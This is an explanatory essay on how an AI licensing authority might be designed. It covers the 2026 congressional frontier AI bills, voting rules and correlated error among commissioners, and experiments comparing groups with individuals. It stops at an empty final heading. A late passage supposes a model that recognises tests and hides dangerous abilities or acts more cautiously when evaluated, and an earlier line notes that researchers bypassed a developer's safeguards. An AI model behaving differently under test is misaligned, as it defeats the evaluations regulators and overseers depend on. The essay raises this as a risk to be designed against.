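# Commissions, advisory committees and recorded dissent in an AI licensing authority

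## The licensing decision and who would make it

An AI licensing authority is a public body whose permission a developer needs before training, using or releasing a powerful AI model, usually a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, and laws tend to define them by the computing power used in training or by the developer's spending. No US statute has created such an authority. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the think tank AEI explains in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

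The idea of a licence is older than those laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended one to a Senate committee in May 2023. The Trump administration then set about removing regulation that it saw as a burden in the race with China, according to another think-tank report, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By December 2026 the mood in Congress had changed again, and several bills would let the federal government block a model. They differ in who would hold that power and whose advice that person would have to hear.

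### One application and three ways to fail

Suppose a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for frontier models in the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, and wants to sell access to it. The developer's licence application would describe the model, its intended uses, and its results in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would also cover the safeguards, the plan for handling incidents, an outside assessor's findings, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief could copy). The *FRONTIER Act* would require large developers to publish frameworks on most of these points, but not to apply for a licence. An authority could also require an application before training starts, when there is no model to test and reviewers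 have only forecasts.

The authority can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. It might require the developer to keep the weights private or to apply again after a major change. It can also suspend a licence, for instance after an incident.

Much of the judgement depends on a probability. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark is that a model's anticipated benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. If B is the expected benefit, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the model causes one, approval is right only when B > p × L, or equivalently when p is below B/L. With illustrative values of $20 billion for B and $1 trillion for L, the break-even chance is 2%. After reading the same file, a reviewer who puts p at 1% should approve the model, while one who puts it at 4% should refuse. Tests narrow the range of plausible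 values, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate p.

If the authority licenses a model it should have refused and the developer publishes the weights, the mistake is close to permanent, because copies stay in circulation whatever the authority does next. The authority can correct a wrongful refusal at the next application, but in the meantime people miss out on the model's benefits, and they may never know it.

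The last way an authority can fail is by deciding too slowly. A slow review holds back a useful model, as a refusal would, if the developer must wait for a licence, but it lets a dangerous model out if the developer may go ahead unless someone objects. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in comments on a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations.

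### Why one public decider, and in what form

When several developers have similar models and each decides alone whether to release, the most optimistic or most hurried of them determines when such a model comes out, whatever the others think. This is the main reason to give the decision to a single public authority, but that authority's mistakes then bind everyone.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) bases his case for congressional action on experience with social media, where he believes Congress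 failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Neither argument settles what form the public decision-maker should take.

The simplest arrangement is a single administrator who holds the agency's power to decide. At the Federal Aviation Administration, staff examine a new aircraft design, but the legal power to certify it belongs to the agency's head. A commission gives the power to several members with equal votes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has five seats. Any commission needs a voting rule, which sets how many votes are needed to approve, and a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The nuclear commission decides by majority, with a quorum of three. Congress has often barred the president from dismissing commissioners at will, the protection at issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

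An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who advise the decision-maker, who need not follow their advice. The US Food and Drug Administration convenes such committees on difficult drug applications. The members discuss the evidence in public and often vote on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the agency then makes its own decision. Some expert bodies, such as the scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act, can also raise concerns without being asked.

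Recorded dissent is a disagreement with the decision, written down with its reasons and kept or published. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, names the members who voted against each decision and states what they would have preferred.

A legislature can combine these arrangements. It could require an administrator to consult a committee and publish the committee's objections, or let a commission consult nobody and publish only the result. Adding members to a commission does not guarantee fewer mistakes, because several members can make the same mistake (a shared error) when they rely on the same evidence, have the same training or face the same pressure.

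### Three bills that put the decision in the Commerce Department

The three main frontier AI bills before Congress at the start of December 2026 would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). By that account, none of the three gives the decision to a commission.

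The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its regulator is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the President appoints every other under secretary in the department and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes this difference to a quirk of naming, since an earlier draft gave most of the job to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The July bill would still let the Secretary fill a central post in AI regulation without a confirmation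 hearing.

The Under Secretary would license independent verification organisations, the private assessors that check AI models. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain one to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. Because the bill does not require approval before a model goes on sale, the equivalent of a wrongful approval would usually be the Secretary's failure to issue such an order.

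Outside experts have a narrow role. The House's July text calls for procedures for forming expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, but these panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking assessors' licences. The summary of the emergency power mentions no panel, so the Secretary could suspend a model, or decline to, without consulting one.

The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and send the order to Congress, but the summary mentions no duty to record objections from staff or experts. Under the July text, referrals would also go to state attorneys general who opt in, so those officials could learn that an assessor had raised an alarm and the Secretary had not acted. They could do little about it at the federal level, because the bill would make the Secretary's order the only way any federal body could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic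 risk.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. It still relies on private assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version barred states from adding their own rules on audits and catastrophic-risk reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. State laws bear on the worry about a single decider because they give somebody else a chance to catch a mistake. Congress has not settled whether to keep them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws.

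Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law in the strict sense because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A model would stay off the market while its case was undecided, the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's default. The regulator would decide, but MONITOR also leaves the testing to independent verification organisations.

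The SAFE AI Act relies on the government's own testers. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they were still seeking expert input on the text. Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

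The choice of tester determines what evidence a single decision-maker sees. Under FRONTIER, the developer hires the assessor, who then has a commercial reason to keep the client. The July text includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires a finding of independence to limit this problem. SAFE removes the client relationship by using government evaluators, but they would work for the same administration as the Secretary who decides, so both could face the same political pressure.

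Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft, which *Politico* published in October. It too relies on one department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the draft would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, and would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

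### Control without a licensing law

The government was already influencing releases while these bills were in draft. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up reviews of advanced AI that Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) described as voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. That month, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

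The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first making a public rule. Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis. Mills points to safeguards that researchers had bypassed, while *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, cites the models' advanced hacking abilities and says that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems".

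Export law does have a procedure for disagreement over licence applications, but the decision to require a licence comes earlier. In 1995, Executive Order 12981 gave the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review applications for export licences. A department that objected could appeal to an interagency committee, which decided by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The law also keeps application files largely confidential, so the public would not normally learn of a department's objection.

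By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a statute would add less to the government's power than to the procedure for using it. It would provide a named decision-maker, a defined application and reasons that a court can examine.

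### Two proposals for a board

Google and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, have proposed a board modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its board includes people from the industry, with public members in the majority. On an AI board, industry members would bring expertise that is scarce in government, but they would also help govern their own competitors and former colleagues. Members of the panels that hear FINRA's disciplinary cases may write dissents.

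In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the bill did not become law. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. These were one member from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, the security of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leaders of the two legislative chambers would have chosen the other four. California's open-meetings law requires state boards to report how each member voted, so the public would have known which members disagreed, but not necessarily their reasons.

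This board's main power would have been to approve regulations, including updates to the definition of the models that the bill covered. It would not have licensed individual models. Developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release a model, but the bill would have banned them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

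In the table, "none mentioned" means that the summary of the July FRONTIER Act, or Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the later bills, mentions no such provision.

| Proposal or practice | Who decides | Who must be heard | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary licenses assessors; Commerce Secretary may suspend a model | Private assessors; expert panels on assessors' licences only | Reasons for each order go to Congress; no dissent mentioned |
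| FRONTIER Act, revised | Regulator in the Commerce Department; government may block a model | Private assessors | None mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department, before release | Private assessors | None mentioned |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary may block release | Government evaluators inside companies | None mentioned |
| Google and Hassabis proposal | A board in the style of FINRA | At FINRA, industry and public members sit on the board | At FINRA, disciplinary panel members may write dissents |
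| Federal practice in 2026 | White House and Commerce Department officials | Other departments, on export licence applications | Departments may appeal; files largely confidential |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Developers decide on release; nine-member board approves regulations | Experts and industry hold seats on the board | Each member's vote public; reasons optional |

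## How much a group can reduce one decider's error

The usual argument for giving a decision to several people rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people choose between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote, that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that their errors are statistically independent. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) defends the claim that larger groups are more reliable, at least under suitable conditions, but rejects as untenable the claim that huge groups are infallible.

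### Five members who judge independently

If each member of an authority judges applications correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the model deserves a licence, an administrator who decides alone is wrong in 20% of cases. A commission of five that decides by majority is wrong only when at least three members are wrong. If they err independently, the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. The chance of four is 0.6% and of five 0.03%, so the commission is wrong in 5.8% of cases.

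The first few added members reduce error the most. A group of three would be wrong 10.4% of the time, a group of seven 3.3% and a group of nine 2.0%. Going from one member to three removes almost ten percentage points of error, while going from seven to nine removes a little over one.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions, and a licensing authority would fit several of them poorly. The theorem requires exactly two options, but an authority can also approve with conditions. It also requires equally competent members. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%, a majority vote is wrong in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10% for the best member alone. A legislature could avoid this by giving the decision to the best member if it knew who that was, but the encyclopedia notes that designers often don't know.

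The 5.8% is an average over close and lopsided votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the reliability of a majority for a given margin. If each member has probability p of being right and q of being wrong, a majority with margin d is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d). For the five-member commission, a 5–0 vote is right 99.9% of the time and a 4–1 vote 98.5%. A 3–2 vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one member, because the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's. About a quarter of the commission's decisions would be 3–2.

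### When members share a reading of the evidence

Now suppose that half the time all five members share one reading of the evidence, perhaps because they all rely on the same summary. They then all vote the same way, and the commission is wrong 20% of the time. In the other half of cases the members judge independently, and the commission is wrong 5.8% of the time. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, 12.9%, so it has lost about half of its advantage over the administrator.

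Adding members does little about this. A commission of nine would still be wrong 11.0% of the time, and a commission of any size would be wrong at least 10% of the time, because adding members does not reduce the shared half.

Secret ballots stop members from influencing one another's votes, but members who have read the same misleading report will still tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and includes shared concepts and methods among them. If a file is misleading enough, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and the theorem then implies that a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each member has only a 40% chance of judging the file correctly, a majority of five has a 32% chance. A large group therefore "cannot beat the facts", as the encyclopedia puts it, and does at best as well as the evidence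 allows.

### How many votes to approve

A majority rule treats wrongful approval and wrongful refusal alike. A legislature that fears wrongful approval more can require four or all five of the commission's five votes for approval, and one that fears wrongful refusal more can require fewer. The table gives the chance that the commission approves a model it should refuse, and the chance that it refuses one it should license.

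| Votes needed to approve | Wrongful approval, independent members | Wrongful refusal, independent members | Wrongful approval, reading shared half the time | Wrongful refusal, reading shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67.2% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 10.0% |
| Two | 26.3% | 0.7% | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| Three (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26.3% | 10.3% | 23.1% |
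| All five | 0.03% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 43.6% |

If members judge independently, requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrongful approvals, but it also refuses two out of three models that deserve a licence. If members share the same reading half the time, unanimity still refuses 44% of deserving models, and wrongful approvals remain at 10%. Unanimity gives each member a veto, which can prevent a wrongful approval only if at least one member sees the problem.

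A vacancy can also make the authority stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. If one seat is empty and approval still takes three votes, wrongful approval falls to 2.7% and wrongful refusal rises to 18.1%.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out which rule is best. In their hierarchy, a project moves up a chain of reviewers and needs approval from each one, as under unanimity. In their polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a project alone. Several AI developers with similar models, each free to release, form a polyarchy. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging a dangerous model, the chance that at least one released it would be 67.2%.

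A hierarchy also needs fewer reviews on average than a committee of the same size, because it stops at the first refusal. With the same 80% accuracy, a chain of five would need an average of 1.2 reviews for a model that should be refused and 3.4 for one that should be licensed, while a committee of five always carries out five. However, the committee's members can work at the same time, whereas the chain's reviewers must work in turn.

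In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the best number of votes to require for approval depends on how accurate the members are and on a ratio called β. β is the chance that a project is bad times the loss from approving it, divided by the chance that it is good times the gain from approving it. When β is 1 and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, majority rule is best. The worse the projects that come before a committee, the more votes it should require.

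With the illustrative figures of a $20 billion benefit and a $1 trillion catastrophe, approving a model that causes the catastrophe costs a net $980 billion. For the five members with 80% accuracy, a majority rule is best when the chance of catastrophe before review is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. Requiring four votes is best from there up to about 57%, and unanimity is best only above that. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, requiring four votes becomes better than requiring three at 0.8%. So a very large possible loss does not by itself justify unanimity, because most of the models that a unanimity rule blocked would have been safe, and their lost benefits accumulate.

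In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. But they were writing about economic projects in general, and their later results imply that polyarchies compare less favourably with hierarchies as the loss from a bad project grows.

### Averaging estimates of risk

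A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how likely each member thinks a catastrophe is, so a member who puts the chance at 1.9% and one who puts it at 0.01% may both vote to approve. A commission could instead ask each member for a probability and average the answers. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, explain that groups often vote anyway because members who want different outcomes have a reason to exaggerate their evidence, and a yes-or-no vote leaves them less room to do so.

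If members do report honestly, the value of averaging depends on how far their errors go together. Let σ² be the variance of each member's error, a measure of how widely estimates scatter around the truth, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding members shrinks the second term, because their separate errors cancel, but leaves the first unchanged, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share.

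Suppose each member's estimate is typically off by one percentage point (σ = 1), which is a lot when the break-even chance is 2%. If the errors are independent, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error to 0.45 points, and adding a sixth reduces it to 0.41. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error only to 0.77 points, a sixth reduces it to 0.76, and no number of members brings it below 0.71.

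A correlated group can also be measured by how many independent experts it is worth. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, gives this number as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] for n members with correlation ρ, a formula from the statisticians Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.67 independent experts and six are worth 1.71, and the number approaches 2 as the group grows.

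Measured correlations between experts are often higher than that. Forecasts of *Time* magazine's advertising pages by thirteen of its managers and sales staff had a mean correlation of 0.60, and Broomell and Budescu cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate the problem somewhat because they compare the experts' estimates rather than their errors, and two accurate forecasters will give similar estimates.

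A single correlation figure can mislead. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports earlier theoretical work showing that different patterns of dependence can give very different majority accuracy, even when the correlations between pairs of voters are the same. Who copies whom matters, which is one reason to look at how members behave.

### What members do with their votes

So far each member has read the file carefully and voted accordingly. Economists have found reasons why a sensible member might do neither.

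A unanimity rule can give a member reason to vote against their own reading of a file. In the 1990s Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, and their reasoning also applies to a commission that must be unanimous to approve. A member's vote can change the outcome only if the other four have all voted to approve. Suppose that half of all applications deserve a licence, that members regard wrongful approval and wrongful refusal as equally bad, and that one member reads a file as unfavourable. If the other four have voted according to their own readings and all approve, there are four favourable readings against one, and the odds are 64 to 1 that the model is safe, so the fifth member should approve it too.

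But every member can reason this way, which makes each approval weaker evidence of a favourable reading. In equilibrium, where no member could do better by voting differently, a member with an unfavourable reading still approves 56% of the time. Wrongful approvals rise from 0.03% to 11.1%, and wrongful refusals are 37.2%. Both error rates are lower under a simple majority, at 5.8% each.

This depends heavily on how members weigh the two errors. If they regarded a wrongful approval as 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, they would override their own reading only about 2% of the time, and wrongful approvals would stay near 0.05%. The model also leaves out discussion. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added a non-binding straw poll before the vote. According to Li and Suen's summary, members who want the same thing then reveal what they know under any voting rule, but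 members whose preferences are known to differ do not reveal everything, whatever the rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that, contrary to the prediction, laboratory juries that had to be unanimous convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries. The effect is therefore a weak argument against unanimity for a commission that talks before it votes, and the wrongful refusals in the table are a stronger one.

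Members may also leave the work to each other. Reading an application properly takes weeks, and everyone benefits from a good decision whoever did the reading. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, shows that members of a group will then gather less information than would be best for the group. A single administrator's judgement always decides the case. In the example, one member's vote on a five-member commission is decisive only when the other four split evenly, which happens 15% of the time, and on a nine-member commission this falls to 5%. If lighter work reduced every member's accuracy from 80% to 67%, the five-member commission would be wrong 20.5% of the time, about as often as one careful administrator.

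The remedies for this problem conflict to some extent. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, conclude that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly. Li and Suen favour committing in advance to a higher standard of evidence than members would choose once they had the facts. Members who hope to approve then work harder, because they know that thin evidence will lead to a refusal. But Persico finds that a voting rule close to unanimity can be the best one only if each member's information is accurate enough. If each member is right 80% of the time, a commission of five that needs unanimity to approve refuses 67% of the models it should license. At 99% accuracy, it refuses 5%.

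In licensing, most of the information comes from a company that wants a particular answer, and this can make a single decider better than a group. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, models a committee that receives evidence from a lobbyist who always wants approval. Members can also investigate, which takes effort. The best arrangement in this model is to let the most demanding member decide alone. That member would investigate unless nearly certain, so the lobbyist supplies enough evidence to make investigating unnecessary. Any other voting rule approves bad policies at least as often and good ones no more often, and requires at least as much effort from the members.

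Akkar's result holds only if the lobbyist chooses a test, runs it and publishes the outcome whatever it is. A developer that can run ten tests and submit the best three does not meet this condition. The model therefore supports a single strict decider mainly where the law requires developers to register tests beforehand and disclose every result. It also assumes that the legislature can identify the most demanding member and that nobody can corrupt that person.

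Corruption and pressure are a separate reason to have several members. *A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that it can be worth adding members who do no investigating, because an interested party then has more people to win over. The risk of capture also makes agreement less reassuring. *When Consensus Acquits* notes that an honest panel and a captured one look most alike when they are unanimous, and cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict.

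Members can follow the chair without anyone being corrupt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each member copies an opinion leader's judgement with some probability. If the chair of a five-member commission is right 80% of the time, and each other member copies the chair half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the majority is wrong in 16.7% of cases. If all five instead shared a single reading half the time and otherwise judged independently, the majority would be wrong in only 12.9% of cases, even though the average correlation between members would be higher (0.5 against 0.35). The chair's influence does more harm because, when the chair is wrong, the members judging independently are usually too few to win the vote.

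These figures leave out the benefits of discussion. Members who share what they know each become better informed, but their judgements also become more alike, so a commission has to weigh higher individual accuracy against lower independence. Discussion helps most when members start out with different information.

### Where shared error would come from in AI licensing

The members of an AI licensing authority would start with much the same information. The developer trains the model, knows it best, and runs many of the tests. Even under the FRONTIER Act's system of private assessors, each application would usually come with findings from only one assessor, a firm the developer had hired.

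Suppose the tests miss the danger in 5% of dangerous models, and every member then votes to approve. In the other 95%, members judge independently with 80% accuracy. A majority of five would wrongly approve 10.5% of dangerous models, compared with 5.8% if the tests never failed. Requiring a unanimous vote to approve could not reduce the figure below 5%. Adding two members would reduce it to 8.2%, while keeping the original five and adding a second test that independently misses 5% would reduce it further, to 6.0%.

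The second test has to fail independently of the first, however. If half of its failures coincided with the first test's, the figure would be 8.1%, about the same as for two extra members. Failures could easily overlap like this if two assessors use the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If a benchmark omits a dangerous ability, both assessors will miss it, and if its questions are in the training data, both will report wrong scores for the same reason.

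Assessors who use AI models to grade test results add another shared cause of error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven developers judge how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one statement follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

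More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. More judges of the same kind would not have helped much either, because at that correlation no panel can be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which humans disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. The judges were also AI graders doing language exercises, so the result is a warning about automated grading but is little evidence of how correlated the errors of human commissioners would be.

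A model that behaves differently when tested is the hardest case. If it recognises a test and hides a dangerous ability, or acts more cautiously than in ordinary use, every member receives the same reassuring results. A second test helps only if the model does not recognise it too. In the example, a model that detected both tests would return the authority to 10.5%, however many assessors the authority had paid for. Evidence of another kind, such as records of the model's behaviour in limited real use, is more likely to fail independently of the tests.

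Few people have built or tested a frontier model, and most of them have worked at a handful of companies. Broomell and Budescu trace correlation between experts to shared data, similar training and similar methods, all of which would apply to these experts. Their formulas imply that adding a somewhat weaker expert from elsewhere can improve an estimate more than adding a better one with the same background. Suppose one expert's estimates correlate 0.7 with the truth. Averaging them with those of an equally good colleague, whose estimates correlate 0.9 with the first expert's, raises the figure only to 0.72. Averaging them instead with those of an outsider, whose estimates correlate 0.6 with the truth and 0.4 with the first expert's, raises it to 0.78.

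This favours reserving seats for different fields, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Reserved seats would not be enough by themselves, because in Broomell and Budescu's model, agreement between experts depends most on how closely the pieces of evidence they receive agree with one another. A biologist and a security engineer who both read the developer's test report have different training but the same evidence. To get more independent judgements, the authority would have to let them order their own tests.

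## What tests of groups against individuals have found

Testing whether real groups make fewer mistakes than individuals requires a task that has a known right answer and that people can do both alone and together. Economists have built such tasks around interest rates, which most central banks set by committee. Alan Blinder left the US rate-setting committee believing that committees were slow to act. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that belief on students in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, and the work appeared in a journal in 2005.

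### Students setting interest rates

Blinder and Morgan ran two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students, most of them Princeton undergraduates. The same people played alone and as a group, so the researchers could compare each group with its own members.

One task used a simulated urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point in the first ten draws, one colour's share rose to 70%. Players drew balls until they felt ready to guess which colour had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess.

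In the other task, students set the interest rate of a model economy for 20 simulated quarters. Sometime in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently, and the students had to notice this amid random noise and move the rate in the right direction. They lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target.

In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), the Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot ran a similar interest-rate game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (LSE). In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan repeated their own game with 252 students at Berkeley. The LSE game deducted four times as many points for the same miss, so its scores are not comparable with those from the other games.

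| Experiment | Groups | Average score alone | Average score in groups | Data seen before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, urn | 20 of five | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 draws alone, 6.6 in groups |
| Princeton, interest rates | 20 of five | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 quarters alone, 2.30 in groups |
| LSE, interest rates | 34 of five | 41 | 68 | Not reported |
| Berkeley, interest rates | 21 of four, 21 of eight | 81.1 | 86.6 | About 3.3 quarters for both |

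The groups did better than individuals every time, but by less than Condorcet's theorem would predict. In both Princeton experiments, students playing alone got the direction of the change wrong 15.7% of the time. If five such players erred independently, a majority would be wrong only 3.0% of the time. The actual groups were wrong 10.7% of the time with the urn and 9.5% with interest rates, which is about two-fifths to half of the predicted improvement. One likely reason is that all five members of a group watched the same draws or the same economic figures, so an unlucky run misled them all.

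Some of the groups' lead came from the individuals' inexperience. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play in the urn task, the gap in accuracy shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 2.9. At Berkeley, students playing alone averaged 77 points before they had played in a group and about 85 afterwards, close to the groups' 86.6. At the LSE, individuals averaged 51 in the last four rounds, still well below the committees' 68. The students had learned some of what they knew by then from their groups, so these later comparisons probably understate what a group adds.

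Lombardelli and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to the voting rule. Members did not have to agree on a rate, because a computer took the median of their five votes, and this stopped one or two bad players from doing much damage. The researchers attributed the rest to members learning from each other's votes, which everyone could see. Committees scored significantly higher than their second-best member did in the final individual rounds, but no higher than their best. The researchers still favoured a committee, since it is hard to tell beforehand who the best member will be.

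Discussion made no clear difference to the committees' scores. Those that could discuss their decisions averaged 67 points, and those that could only see each other's votes averaged 69, a gap small enough to be chance. But all the members had the same figures, so they had few facts to tell each other.

Blinder's belief about speed turned out to be wrong, at least by the measure he and Morgan chose, which was how much data players waited for before acting. Groups waited for no more data than individuals did. Blinder and Morgan kept no systematic record of clock time, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer in the urn experiment. These results suggest that a licensing commission need not demand more tests than an administrator would, but they give no reason to think that the commission would finish as quickly.

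Each Princeton group played some rounds by majority rule and others by unanimity. The scores were almost identical (88.0 and 88.6 in the interest-rate game), because once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along immediately. In the calculations for a five-member commission, by contrast, unanimity blocked two out of three deserving models. Those calculations assume that members stick to their own readings and that a failure to agree means a refusal, whereas in the experiments the researchers waited until the group agreed, and every member earned the same score. A commissioner who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe has much more reason to hold out than those students had.

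### More members, or a leader

The Berkeley experiment also tested whether larger groups do better. Groups of eight outscored groups of four by 2.3 points, partly because they happened to be assigned abler members. After Blinder and Morgan allowed for members' ability, the difference was 1.3 points and only weakly significant. The larger groups changed the rate slightly less often, which saved them the charge for each change, but they didn't move it in the right direction more often. These findings fit the theoretical result that the first few members added to a group reduce error the most.

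In half of the Berkeley groups, the student with the highest individual score became leader. Leaders reported the group's decision, broke ties and earned double points. They averaged 10.8 points more than the rest of their group in the individual rounds, but groups with leaders scored no higher than groups without. The average skill of all the members predicted a group's score much better than the leader's skill did.

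Blinder and Morgan caution that their leaders had 90 minutes with strangers and little real authority. The task also involved solving a problem with a goal that everyone shared, and it included no crises. Even so, the result counts against relying on an expert chair to make up for weak colleagues. Weaker players gained more from joining a group than stronger ones did, so a commission of experts might gain less than these students did.

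### An appeals board that moved from three members to one

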